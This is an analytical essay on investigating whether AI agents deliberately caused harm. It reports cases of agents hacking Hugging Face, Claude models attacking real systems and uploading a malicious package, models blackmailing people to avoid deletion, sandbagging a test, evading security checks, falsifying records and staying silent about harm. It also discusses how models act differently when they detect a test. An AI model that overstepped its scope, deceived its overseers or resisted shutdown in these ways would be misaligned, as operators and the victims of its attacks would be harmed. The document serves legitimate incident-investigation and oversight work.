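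When instructions are broad, it is hard to tell interpreted actions from self-initiated ones. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to complete a task. If the attack counts as an extreme interpretation of "solve this exercise", then almost anything an agent does while it has a task counts as an interpretation, and the category is of little use to investigators. It seems more useful to call an action self-initiated when the person who gave the instruction would not have recognised it as part of the job, and the attack meets that test.

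Even a well-preserved host provides incomplete evidence. Some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, and OpenClaw does not store all the input the model had when it made a decision. Gruber and Hilgert also found that the same request could leave different traces. When they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of things to check regularly. They tested one version of one program on one operating system, and other software may keep far less. Other researchers had earlier studied AutoGen, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents, and recovered no structured record of tool calls.

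### When nobody comes forward

If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face would still have had the server name, the outside account and the logs from the Modal customer's program. It had already reported the break-in to law enforcement. Investigators could have demanded connection records from the companies that hosted the account and the program, and those records might well have led to OpenAI's network.

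OpenAI could then have replied that an intruder had taken over its Artifactory server and used it to attack others. Outsiders would have found this very hard to disprove, because somebody really had taken over the server. Only the agents' transcripts could show that the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and investigators would probably have needed a court order to get them from OpenAI.

A private operator running a downloaded model would be harder to identify. Investigators would have no provider's records, so they would have to find the machine and seize it before the operator wiped it. The settings file might name the model, but an operator can rename a model or retrain it until it no longer behaves like the original.

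If investigators recovered the model, they could give it the same task many times and see how often its actions matched the logs. The results would vary from run to run, and other models might act the same way, so the test could strengthen or weaken the case that this model was responsible but could not prove it.

Some investigations would probably have to stop at "an AI agent, operator unknown". A victim can still do a lot to protect itself without knowing the operator. Hugging Face closed the holes in its systems and cancelled the stolen credentials before it knew who the intruder was. But it could only shut the agents out of its own network. On 19 July, six days after losing that access, OpenAI's agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems, and they stopped only when OpenAI began shutting down the tests.

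## Showing that the AI acted deliberately

Investigators who have identified the agent still have to explain why it acted. In the imagined power cut, they might know that the grid company's maintenance agent took both lines out of service without instructions, but not whether it misread a date or planned a blackout.

Alarming AI behaviour has repeatedly turned out to have an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models' motives, lists ten cases. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. This looked like self-preservation, but the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, and they stopped interfering once researchers told them that the shutdown took priority. The ten cases were chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often alarming behaviour is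 innocent.

They call a harmful act a mistake if the AI did not realise it was causing harm, and misalignment if the AI knowingly went against the user's intentions. An engineered crisis requires more than misalignment in this sense, because an agent can knowingly break a rule without wanting a crisis.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes of an incident into three groups and list the information that would test each. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information it was given. Cognitive errors are flaws in how it noticed, understood, decided or acted. Applied to the maintenance schedule, their approach might look like this:

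| Possible cause | Group | Information that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded cheap schedules and ignored risk | System | Training documents and change logs |
| A forecasting tool returned last week's demand | Contextual | The tool's output, errors and state that day |
| An outsider hid an instruction in a file the agent read | Contextual | A complete record of the agent's inputs |
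| The agent misread a date | Cognitive | Its reasoning text and actions |
| The agent wanted a blackout | Cognitive | Its reasoning text and actions, and access to the same model version for reruns |

Ezell and colleagues count pursuing an undesirable task as a cognitive error, so their framework groups a deliberate blackout with a misread date. The framework is therefore most useful for ruling out other explanations. For example, if the forecasting tool did return last week's demand, investigators may never need to ask about motive.

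### What the agent wrote

The agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts, may reveal its motive. A passage proposing a blackout as a way to get control of the switches would be strong evidence that the agent acted deliberately. But the text does not always reflect why the agent acted, and Anthropic has had to withdraw a conclusion that relied on such text.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

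The incident that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, a model that uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic later showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could evidently interpret the results correctly, but something about the run biased its interpretation. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

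Investigators can also restore a saved run, interrupt it and ask the agent what it is doing. The answers depend heavily on how they ask. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead anyway. Contradictory answers cannot all be honest, but investigators would still have to work out which to believe.

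Reasoning text is more useful as a source of explanations to test. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise. This rules out the theory that it thought the target was fake and suggests it had misunderstood what it was allowed to do. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

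### Plans and cover-ups

Planning across many steps is good evidence that an act was not a slip. Within its first 70 actions, Mythos 5 decided to upload the package, and it published it around action 1,400. In between, it tried many email providers, searched for a phone number it could use to register, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It kept finding new ways to reach the same result, which is hard to explain unless it was pursuing that result, though only as a means to its ultimate aim of completing the exercise.

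Investigators would look for preparations by the maintenance agent that make sense only if it expected a blackout. A request for control of the switches that the agent drafted the night before would be suspicious, but much less so if it drafted contingency plans every week.

Persistent behavior can look more planned than it is. Anthropic inserted reminders into saved runs of Mythos 5, telling it to stay within the exercise. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a momentum effect, in which the model continues largely because it has already been doing the same thing. If so, a long series of consistent steps might show little about how firmly an agent holds a goal.

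An agent that hides what it did probably expected somebody to object. Researchers used this idea to test Kimi K2 Thinking, which they had asked to make a small change to some software. An automatic check blocked the change until somebody fixed many old errors, and in 13% of runs Kimi got around the check instead. The researchers then let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it had something to hide, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after cheating, but it never did.

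They concluded that Kimi was lazy and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment. They also listed reasons why the test might have missed it, such as Kimi recognising the test or finding the choice confusing. Investigators learn more from finding a cover-up than from failing to find one, but even a cover-up does not reveal the motive, because an agent might hide a forbidden shortcut in the same way as a planned blackout.

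### Running the agent again

Investigators can run an agent again, as they could the trading model discussed earlier, if its operator has kept the model and a good enough record of the run. They can then change one thing and see whether the agent still acts the same way. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1, in 86% of runs, blackmailed people who were about to delete it. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an apparently harmless line in the prompt that told the model to think about what the situation meant for its goals.

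Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maintenance agent had access to a memo saying that it would take over the switches after any blackout. Engineers restart it 100 times from just before it wrote the schedule, and it takes out both lines in 40 of the runs. They remove that sentence from the memo and run it another 100 times, and it takes out both lines in 5. The difference is 35 percentage points. If the runs are independent, its standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is

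$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{100} + \frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{100}} \approx 0.054$$

or about 5 points. Allowing two standard errors either way, the true difference is probably between 24 and 46 points, so chance is a very poor explanation. If the sentence never made the agent *less* likely to take out the lines, then about 35 of the 40 harmful runs, or seven in eight, happened because of it.

This is strong evidence that the sentence influenced the agent's choice, but weaker evidence that the agent wanted control. Models sometimes treat a surprising document as a hint about what they are supposed to do. For instance, DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a maths test after reading about the consequences of scoring too well, often because it took the document as an instruction to do badly. The maintenance agent might likewise have read the memo as a sign that the company expected a blackout.

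Engineers could test this with two more versions of the memo. In one, a different system takes over the switches after a blackout. In the other, the company has already given the agent the switches, so a blackout would gain it nothing. If the agent took out both lines about 5 times in 100 under each version, a wish for control would be a good explanation. If it still did so about 40 times, the mere mention of a blackout would probably explain its behaviour better. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on this kind of investigation, relies on agreement between independent experiments because there is no record of a model's true motive to check against.

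Randomness limits what even a careful set of reruns can prove about one event. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) divides models' errors into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which is not. The invented result shows a systematic tendency. But the blackout happened in a single run, and the agent sometimes takes out both lines even when it has nothing to gain, so the original run could have been one of those cases.

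The original run can also be unusual. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an unreleased research model recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. The incident alone would have made the model look far more restrained than it was.

The agent may also realise that the rerun is a test. Anthropic simulated the PyPI incident and found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, always after stating that their environment was simulated. Because the models were right about this, Anthropic is cautious about concluding what they would do on a real network. Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Researchers have found Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular kind of misconduct and deliberately engaged in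 that misconduct.

In the invented example, the memo that promises control of the switches looks much more like a test of whether an AI wants power than the memo without that promise. Some of the 35-point difference could therefore come from the model suspecting a test. Engineers can make the two memos equally dramatic and search the reasoning text for signs of suspicion, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it there.

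All of this depends on recreating the situation. Investigators need at least the full message history and a copy of the agent's files, and for close comparisons they also need the exact model version and settings. If the agent used a live outside service, they may need another model to imitate the service's replies. If they restart the agent partway through, it can still see its earlier misbehaviour, which can encourage it to misbehave again.

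### Inside the model and its training

Researchers can also examine activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it produces text. An Anthropic tool turns activations into short written descriptions. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated when taking 234 actions. For 44 of those actions (19%), the descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt that they were simulated.

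The tool's output can include fabricated details. Some of its descriptions of the model's answers to follow-up questions used the phrase "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument that it was safe to continue, so the tool may only have been summarising the text. Anthropic concluded that the results "weakly" suggested a gap between what the model wrote and its internal state.

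Even a perfect interpretability tool could leave the motive unclear. A model may represent disapproval of an act while a separate process drives the act. Any competent maintenance agent should represent the possibility of a blackout when it schedules work on power lines, so finding that concept would prove very little about its motive. Investigators would need evidence that the agent represented the blackout as useful, and that changing this representation changed the schedule.

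Training records can show where a tendency came from. Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, investigated a harmful behaviour that OLMo 2 models developed during one stage of training. Its researchers ranked the training examples by their likely contribution to the behaviour, removed or reversed the top 30,000, and repeated that stage. If the behaviour is weaker in the resulting model than in one retrained on all the original data, those examples probably helped to cause it.

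Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the model's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Some training transcripts contained such reasoning, but it did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding it. Even a clear result would have explained only why the model tended to reason this way. If the grid company found that it had rewarded its agent for gaining wider permissions, the theory that the agent wanted the switches would become more plausible, but investigators would still have to show that this tendency caused the blackout.

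### The inquiry into the Hugging Face agents

The most detailed outside investigation of AI motives so far concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

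The investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

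The three investigators could not read that much text in six days, so they had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators checked what they could and found that the analysis agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which could make its motives look better than they were. The investigators also could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

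The investigators also had to push for complete records. On the second visit they had about 285 transcripts, covering only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check the final collection, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and found the likely sender of 99. About 7% of the transcripts evaluated had been falsified in places, although the falsifications they found were all small and obvious.

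Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive for the attack was to understand the test's scorer, the program that would mark the agents' work. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They had found a way to work out the right answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. They hoped material on Hugging Face would show them how the scorer worked.

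The analysis agents labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. They judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The simpler account, that the agents were stealing test answers, still seems correct but now looks incomplete.

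As far as the investigators know, the check that the agents feared did not exist, and the answers they already had would have passed. Asking what the agents stood to gain would probably not have revealed the motive, because the attack could gain them nothing. The motive makes sense only to someone who knows what the agents mistakenly believed, which the investigators could learn from the transcripts.

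The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. So they could not test the motive by changing the agents' situation, and relied mainly on what the agents had written. But many of these messages are better evidence than answers to an investigator's questions would be, because the agents wrote them to get work done.

There is strong evidence that the agents chose forbidden acts. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but rarely about hiding from people.

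Whether the agents intended harm depends on the harm. They deliberately broke in and took private data because they wanted what it might contain. Disrupting Hugging Face's service would not have helped them, and one agent decided against restarting or deleting the company's machines because of the ethical risk.

Nothing reported shows that the agents sought a crisis or wanted people to depend on them. The analysis agents labeled 66 of the 100 as interested in shared infrastructure or login details, and many agents wanted to make the whole group more capable. In the reported reasoning, the agents linked this to beating the test, not to influence over people. But none of the inquiry's twelve searches through all the transcripts was specifically for a wish to create dependence.

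METR had proposed more thorough investigations before the inquiry began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log serious incidents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The independent researchers would ask what drove the behaviour, how training had produced it, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour changed.

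The investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry had transcripts and interviews but no access to the model, and the agreed scope excluded the training and the agents' willingness to do worse. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which could explain a lot, but the investigators could not follow this up. METR's forthcoming investigation of the Claude incidents may learn more, because Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight weeks with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information.

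### Whether human choices are enough to explain it

Some people would argue that the engineers' decisions explain the events, and that focusing on the agents' motives understates the companies' responsibility. OpenAI gave agents hacking tasks of which an estimated 30 to 40% were impossible, switched off some safeguards, and ran tens of thousands of agents that could reach the same poorly isolated server. Anthropic's models had an internet connection that they should not have had, and Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened without it.

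This is largely right about how to prevent such incidents and who should answer for them. But an open connection only explains why a model *could* attack a stranger, and investigators also want to know why it did. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the two newer models. The safeguards were equally weak for all three, so the difference must come from the models. At Hugging Face, at least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and declined to join.

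Human choices in training also shaped the models, so a company can be responsible for an act that its agent chose deliberately. Even after restricting its agent's access, the grid company would need to know whether the agent was likely to look for a way around the restrictions.

### Proving that an agent kept silent

If the maintenance agent instead foresaw an ordinary overload and did not report it, there would be no harmful command to explain, and investigators would first have to show that the agent knew the overload was coming. A record of the forecast proves that the agent received it, but an agent can overlook a line in a long file. Its later actions may be better evidence. If it moved a repair crew away from the substation that was about to fail, it had probably understood the forecast.

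The engineers would then ask whether the agent's job included warning them and whether it had a way to do so. They should also check their own inboxes, since people can miss automated warnings, as Knight Capital's staff did. If the agent had warned them about 46 of the last 48 overloads it had forecast, its silence about this one would need an explanation.

Such silence was common among the Hugging Face agents. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting people to what was happening, and none did. One agent reasoned that reporting some exposed login details was not its task. Another wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some reported problems to the other agents instead. An agent that never thinks of warning anyone has not decided to stay silent, so investigators should be slow to infer a plan from the lack of a warning.

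Reruns can separate some of these explanations. Engineers could restart the maintenance agent from the moment the forecast arrived, give it a simple way to raise an alarm, and tell it to report any expected overload. If it then warned them nearly every time, it was probably silent originally because its instructions were unclear or it had no way to report the problem. Anthropic saw something similar with a research model that, in a real incident, had gone on to attack strangers after its target went offline. When Anthropic restarted the model near that point and gave it permission to abandon the broken exercise without penalty, it gave up within four turns in every rerun. If the maintenance agent still kept quiet, and did so mainly when a blackout would extend its role, the case for deliberate silence would be much stronger.

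An agent might also avoid finding out relevant facts. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, although Anthropic's research model spent a long time on that question. If the maintenance agent had stopped running the forecasts it normally ran on hot days, investigators would find no sign that it knew about the overload and would have to explain why it had stopped running them.

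## Weighing the evidence and stating a conclusion

Suppose the inquiry into the imagined power cut has established three facts. The grid company's agent could change the maintenance schedule, nobody had authorised it to take both lines out of service on the same day, and a month after the power cut the company gave it a bigger role. Each fact fits both a deliberate act and an innocent explanation, so investigators have to decide how much the three together should change their minds.

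Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives them a way to do it. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 1 in 10,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 9,999. The rule is

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before the evidence} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and evidence with a ratio below 1 lowers them.

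All the numbers in the following example are invented. Investigators start with odds of 1 to 9,999 that an AI system deliberately caused the blackout. An agent that did so by changing the schedule must have had write access to it. If an AI also has such access in one in three ordinary blackouts, the likelihood ratio is 3. (If every grid company gave its agent write access, the ratio would fall to 1.) An unauthorised change is ten times more probable after a deliberate act. The agent's bigger role gets a ratio of only 2, because companies often automate more after an ordinary failure too. The odds are now

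$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times 3 \times 10 \times 2 = \frac{60}{9{,}999}$$

which is a probability of about 0.6%. The evidence has made a deliberate act about sixty times more probable than it was at the start, but it is still very unlikely.

Then the investigators find an authentic record, written the day before, in which the agent plans to cause a blackout to get control of the switches. They give the record a likelihood ratio of 500. The odds become 30,000 to 9,999, or a probability of about 75%.

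That ratio of 500 could come from expecting such a record after half of all deliberate blackouts and one in a thousand others. If one would turn up after one in a hundred others, perhaps because somebody planted it or the agent was drafting an emergency exercise, the ratio is only 50 and the probability that the blackout was deliberate falls to 23%. Finding no record would only roughly halve the odds that it was deliberate, since half of all deliberate blackouts would leave none.

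The result also depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior probability | After the first three facts | After the record of a plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.7% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 75% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.06% | 23% |

Investigators who agree about every piece of evidence can therefore disagree about the conclusion. They should all think a deliberate act is unlikely if they have only the first three facts, but they could reasonably reach different conclusions if they also have the record of a plan.

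### Counting one clue several times

Investigators can multiply likelihood ratios only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose the change log shows no work order, no approver's name and an automatic warning that approval was missing. All three reflect the same fact, that nobody authorised the change. An analyst who treats them as separate clues might multiply by 10 three times instead of once, which raises the probability from 0.6% to 37.5% without any new information. All three could also be wrong together, for example if somebody exported the log without its approval records. To avoid double counting, investigators should ask how surprising each new entry would be to someone who had already accepted the earlier ones.

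Grouping the rival explanations as "not deliberate" can also mislead investigators, because the label covers an ordinary failure, a malfunctioning agent and an attacker using the agent. The record of a plan is strong evidence against an ordinary failure but much weaker evidence against an attacker, who could have told the agent to write the plan. Much of the remaining 25% might therefore be the probability of an attack, so investigators would next look for logins by intruders.

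A more basic objection is that nobody can measure these ratios, so the arithmetic makes guesses look like findings. The English Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2010, when it quashed a murder conviction because an expert on shoe marks had used likelihood ratios without reliable data behind them. The objection is a good reason not to publish "75%" as a measurement. But investigators who avoid numbers still have to weigh the evidence, and other people can't check how they did it. The arithmetic is most useful for showing which assumption matters most, which in this example is whether the record is authentic.

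### Several outages in one week

A run of failures can look like strong evidence of a common culprit, as the outages of November 2026 did to many people. Suppose that major outages happen once a week on average and are independent of one another. The probability of five or more in a given week is then

$$1 - e^{-1}\left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{24}\right) \approx 0.00366$$

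or about 0.37%. But nobody chose the week in advance. People notice a bad week and then ask how unlikely it was, so the more relevant figure is the probability that at least one week in a year is that bad:

$$1 - (1 - 0.00366)^{52} \approx 0.17$$

That is about 17%, and it would be higher if any seven consecutive days counted as a week. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) reports that the researcher Rohit Krishnan found the November run was probably the worst since August 2013. The run was certainly unusual, although some week in any 13-year period has to be the worst.

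The calculation changes again if the outages share a cause. The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites the security firm Qualys, which counted more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that Microsoft had addressed that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. One security executive told the paper that companies often install emergency patches within hours, without full testing.

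Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one week in ten has a rush of patches and an average of three major outages. The other weeks average slightly fewer than one, so the overall average is still one a week. The probability of five or more outages is about 18% in a week of rushed patching and about 2% in a week chosen at random, which is five times the earlier figure. The probability of at least one week with five or more outages in a year rises from 17% to about 64%.

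This greatly weakens the evidence against an AI. Even if an AI attacking many companies were certain to cause five outages in a week, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 divided by the probability of five outages without an attack. That limit is about 270 if the outages are independent, but only about 5 in a week when everyone is known to be rushing out patches.

### Where a prior could come from

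Investigators could estimate a prior by counting past cases of deliberate AI action. No case has been publicly established, but that is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. If investigators had thoroughly examined *n* failures and found no deliberate AI action in any of them, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 3/*n*. To support a prior of 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 thorough investigations, all of failures in which an AI agent could have acted. Far fewer have been done, and few inquiries have looked for deliberate AI action.

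Another way to set a prior is to ask what would have to be true for an AI to have deliberately caused the crisis. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used evidence of means, motive and opportunity to assess whether agents inside four AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against the companies' security. It also expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months, so a prior based on the agents of early 2026 could soon be out of date.

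The rate at which agents misbehave in tests can be misleading evidence about the cause of a crisis. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an *Incident Report* on 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which agents had internet access. In 10 of the runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

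Eight per cent is not even a general rate of overstepping, because it depends on the mix of models tested. Of the seven models, Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, while the other five did not in any of theirs. The runs were also not fully independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its scope.

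More importantly, the agents were trying to finish the exercise, and AISI reported no sign that they wanted a crisis or more authority. To estimate the rate of engineered crises from this figure, investigators would need to know how often agents in ordinary jobs want more influence, and how often they would cause a crisis to get it. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside its tests.

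The 44 incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* can't provide a rate either, because nobody knows how many runs they came from. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting from over 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and two came from companies that wished to stay anonymous. Anthropic's reports on its models supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave.

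The list is still useful for judging which behaviours are possible. Of the 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach with some deception, but no agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence. This is mildly reassuring, though an agent that had succeeded would be less likely to appear on the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

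No single prior for deliberate AI action is well supported. Investigators could ask several people to write down their priors, with reasons, before seeing the evidence. They could then publish the range of conclusions those priors lead to. If the conclusion changes completely depending on the prior, the evidence has not settled the question.

### How sure is sure enough

People have to act before they are certain, and they can make two kinds of mistake. If they wrongly blame an AI for the power cut, the badly set relays may go uncorrected and cause another. A false story can also frighten people. According to *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), conspiracy theories about the November outages prompted people in the US and UK to panic-buy generators and emergency supplies. If investigators miss a deliberate act, the agent and any copies of it keep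 their access.

The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *F* be the cost of acting against an innocent agent and *M* the cost of failing to act against a guilty one. If *p* is the probability that the agent acted deliberately, acting is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

Suppose that pausing the maintenance agent would cost the company $1 million in extra work, while leaving a guilty agent in place would cost $500 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the probability of guilt is above about 0.2%. The company should therefore pause the agent on the first three facts alone, even though it is probably innocent.

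A sudden pause might cost more, perhaps $50 million, if the company's staff had forgotten how to plan maintenance themselves. The threshold would then rise to about 9%. So an agent that makes people depend on it makes switching it off harder to justify. The company could avoid some of this cost by removing the agent's write access but still letting it give advice.

Public blame needs a much higher probability, because a retraction rarely reaches everyone who heard the accusation. If a false accusation did four times as much harm as failing to make a true one, the threshold would be 80%, and even the 75% probability given a record of a plan would fall just short. Delaying an accusation also does less harm once the company has paused the agent, which is a reason to pause early and wait for more evidence before assigning blame. Officials can still tell the public what they know, including that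 an AI system has been paused as a precaution.

Prosecutors need proof beyond reasonable doubt against a person or company, since no court can try an AI agent. Even if investigators were 99% sure that the agent had acted deliberately, prosecutors would still have to show what its operator did or knew. But a company could be negligent even if its agent had only misread a date. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) distinguishes reporting enough to reproduce an incident from keeping the verifiable forensic evidence that a court may require. A hundred reruns might persuade an engineer that an agent tends to cause blackouts, but a court would also want proof that nobody had altered the saved model or its records.

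### Probability and confidence

Two inquiries could both put the probability of a deliberate act at 75% but deserve very different amounts of trust. In the example, the figure depends almost entirely on one record. If that record were forged, the probability would fall back to about 0.6%. Suppose instead that the inquiry had nine independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, for a combined ratio of slightly more than 500. If one clue proved worthless, the probability would fall only to about 61%.

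American intelligence agencies have a convention for reporting this difference. A 2015 directive gives analysts a scale of probability terms, such as "likely" for 55 to 80% and "almost certain" for 95 to 99%. Analysts separately state whether their confidence in a judgement is high, moderate or low, based on the quality of their sources and reasoning. Under the directive, they must not put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. A reader might take "high confidence" to mean "very likely", but an analyst can have high confidence that something is improbable.

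Readers confuse the likelihood of a conclusion with the confidence behind it. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one. Some headlines reported the conclusion but left out the low confidence.

An inquiry into the power cut could follow the same convention and report on each finding separately:

> The company's agent almost certainly chose to take both lines out of service on the same day. Confidence in this judgement is high because three sets of records agree. The agent likely did so to cause a blackout and gain control of the switches. Confidence in this second judgement is low because it depends mainly on one record that only the company has held.

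Investigators should also state what evidence would change their conclusion. Here, an independent copy of the record would raise confidence in it, while evidence that the agent had been writing an emergency exercise would remove most of its support.

### Who should investigate

The grid company is in the best position to start the investigation. It has the logs, knows how its systems normally behave and can disconnect the agent at once. AISI was in a similar position as the operator of its own hacking exercise. It stopped every run within an hour of the alarm, and later said publicly that it had misconfigured some of the tasks and had not been monitoring the runs properly. But AISI disclosed this voluntarily, and a company facing lawsuits has much stronger reasons not to. The grid company is also responsible for its badly set relays, and it may be unable to rerun the model.

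The developer of a model can investigate its motive more thoroughly than anyone else, because it can rerun the model, search its training data and check whether it has behaved similarly elsewhere. But the developer also has a conflict of interest, since a finding that its model deliberately caused a blackout could ruin its business. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports critics' complaint that AI companies largely run the investigations of their own models' break-ins, despite potential conflicts of interest. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the Hugging Face break-in showed the need for stronger requirements to share information.

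A developer can invite outside researchers, as OpenAI did after that break-in, though it limited what they could examine. In a letter published in September 2026, Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the researchers' access to any information (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). METR's Frontier Risk Report had similar weaknesses. METR let any company withdraw silently from the project before approving the release of its private information. METR also says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. Voluntary access is much better than none, but companies with something to hide are the least likely to offer it.

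Air accident investigation offers another model. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States can demand evidence from an airline or a manufacturer, but cannot fine or prosecute them. American law also bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to dispute the wording. Manufacturers and airlines lend the NTSB experts, but the agency decides what goes in the report.

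In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a similar body for cyberattacks and AI. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* says the board would have five members, the power to subpoena evidence, a duty to publish its findings and no regulatory role. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses. In November, DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026) reported that a proposal for such a board had support from both parties.

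The main argument for a board is that it could get evidence from both the operator and the developer, even if they blamed each other. It would also see many cases, so it could compare a strange blackout with others and gradually collect the data needed to estimate a prior. As proposed, though, Markey's board would investigate major cybersecurity incidents, so somebody might have to suspect an intrusion before the board examined an apparently ordinary power cut.

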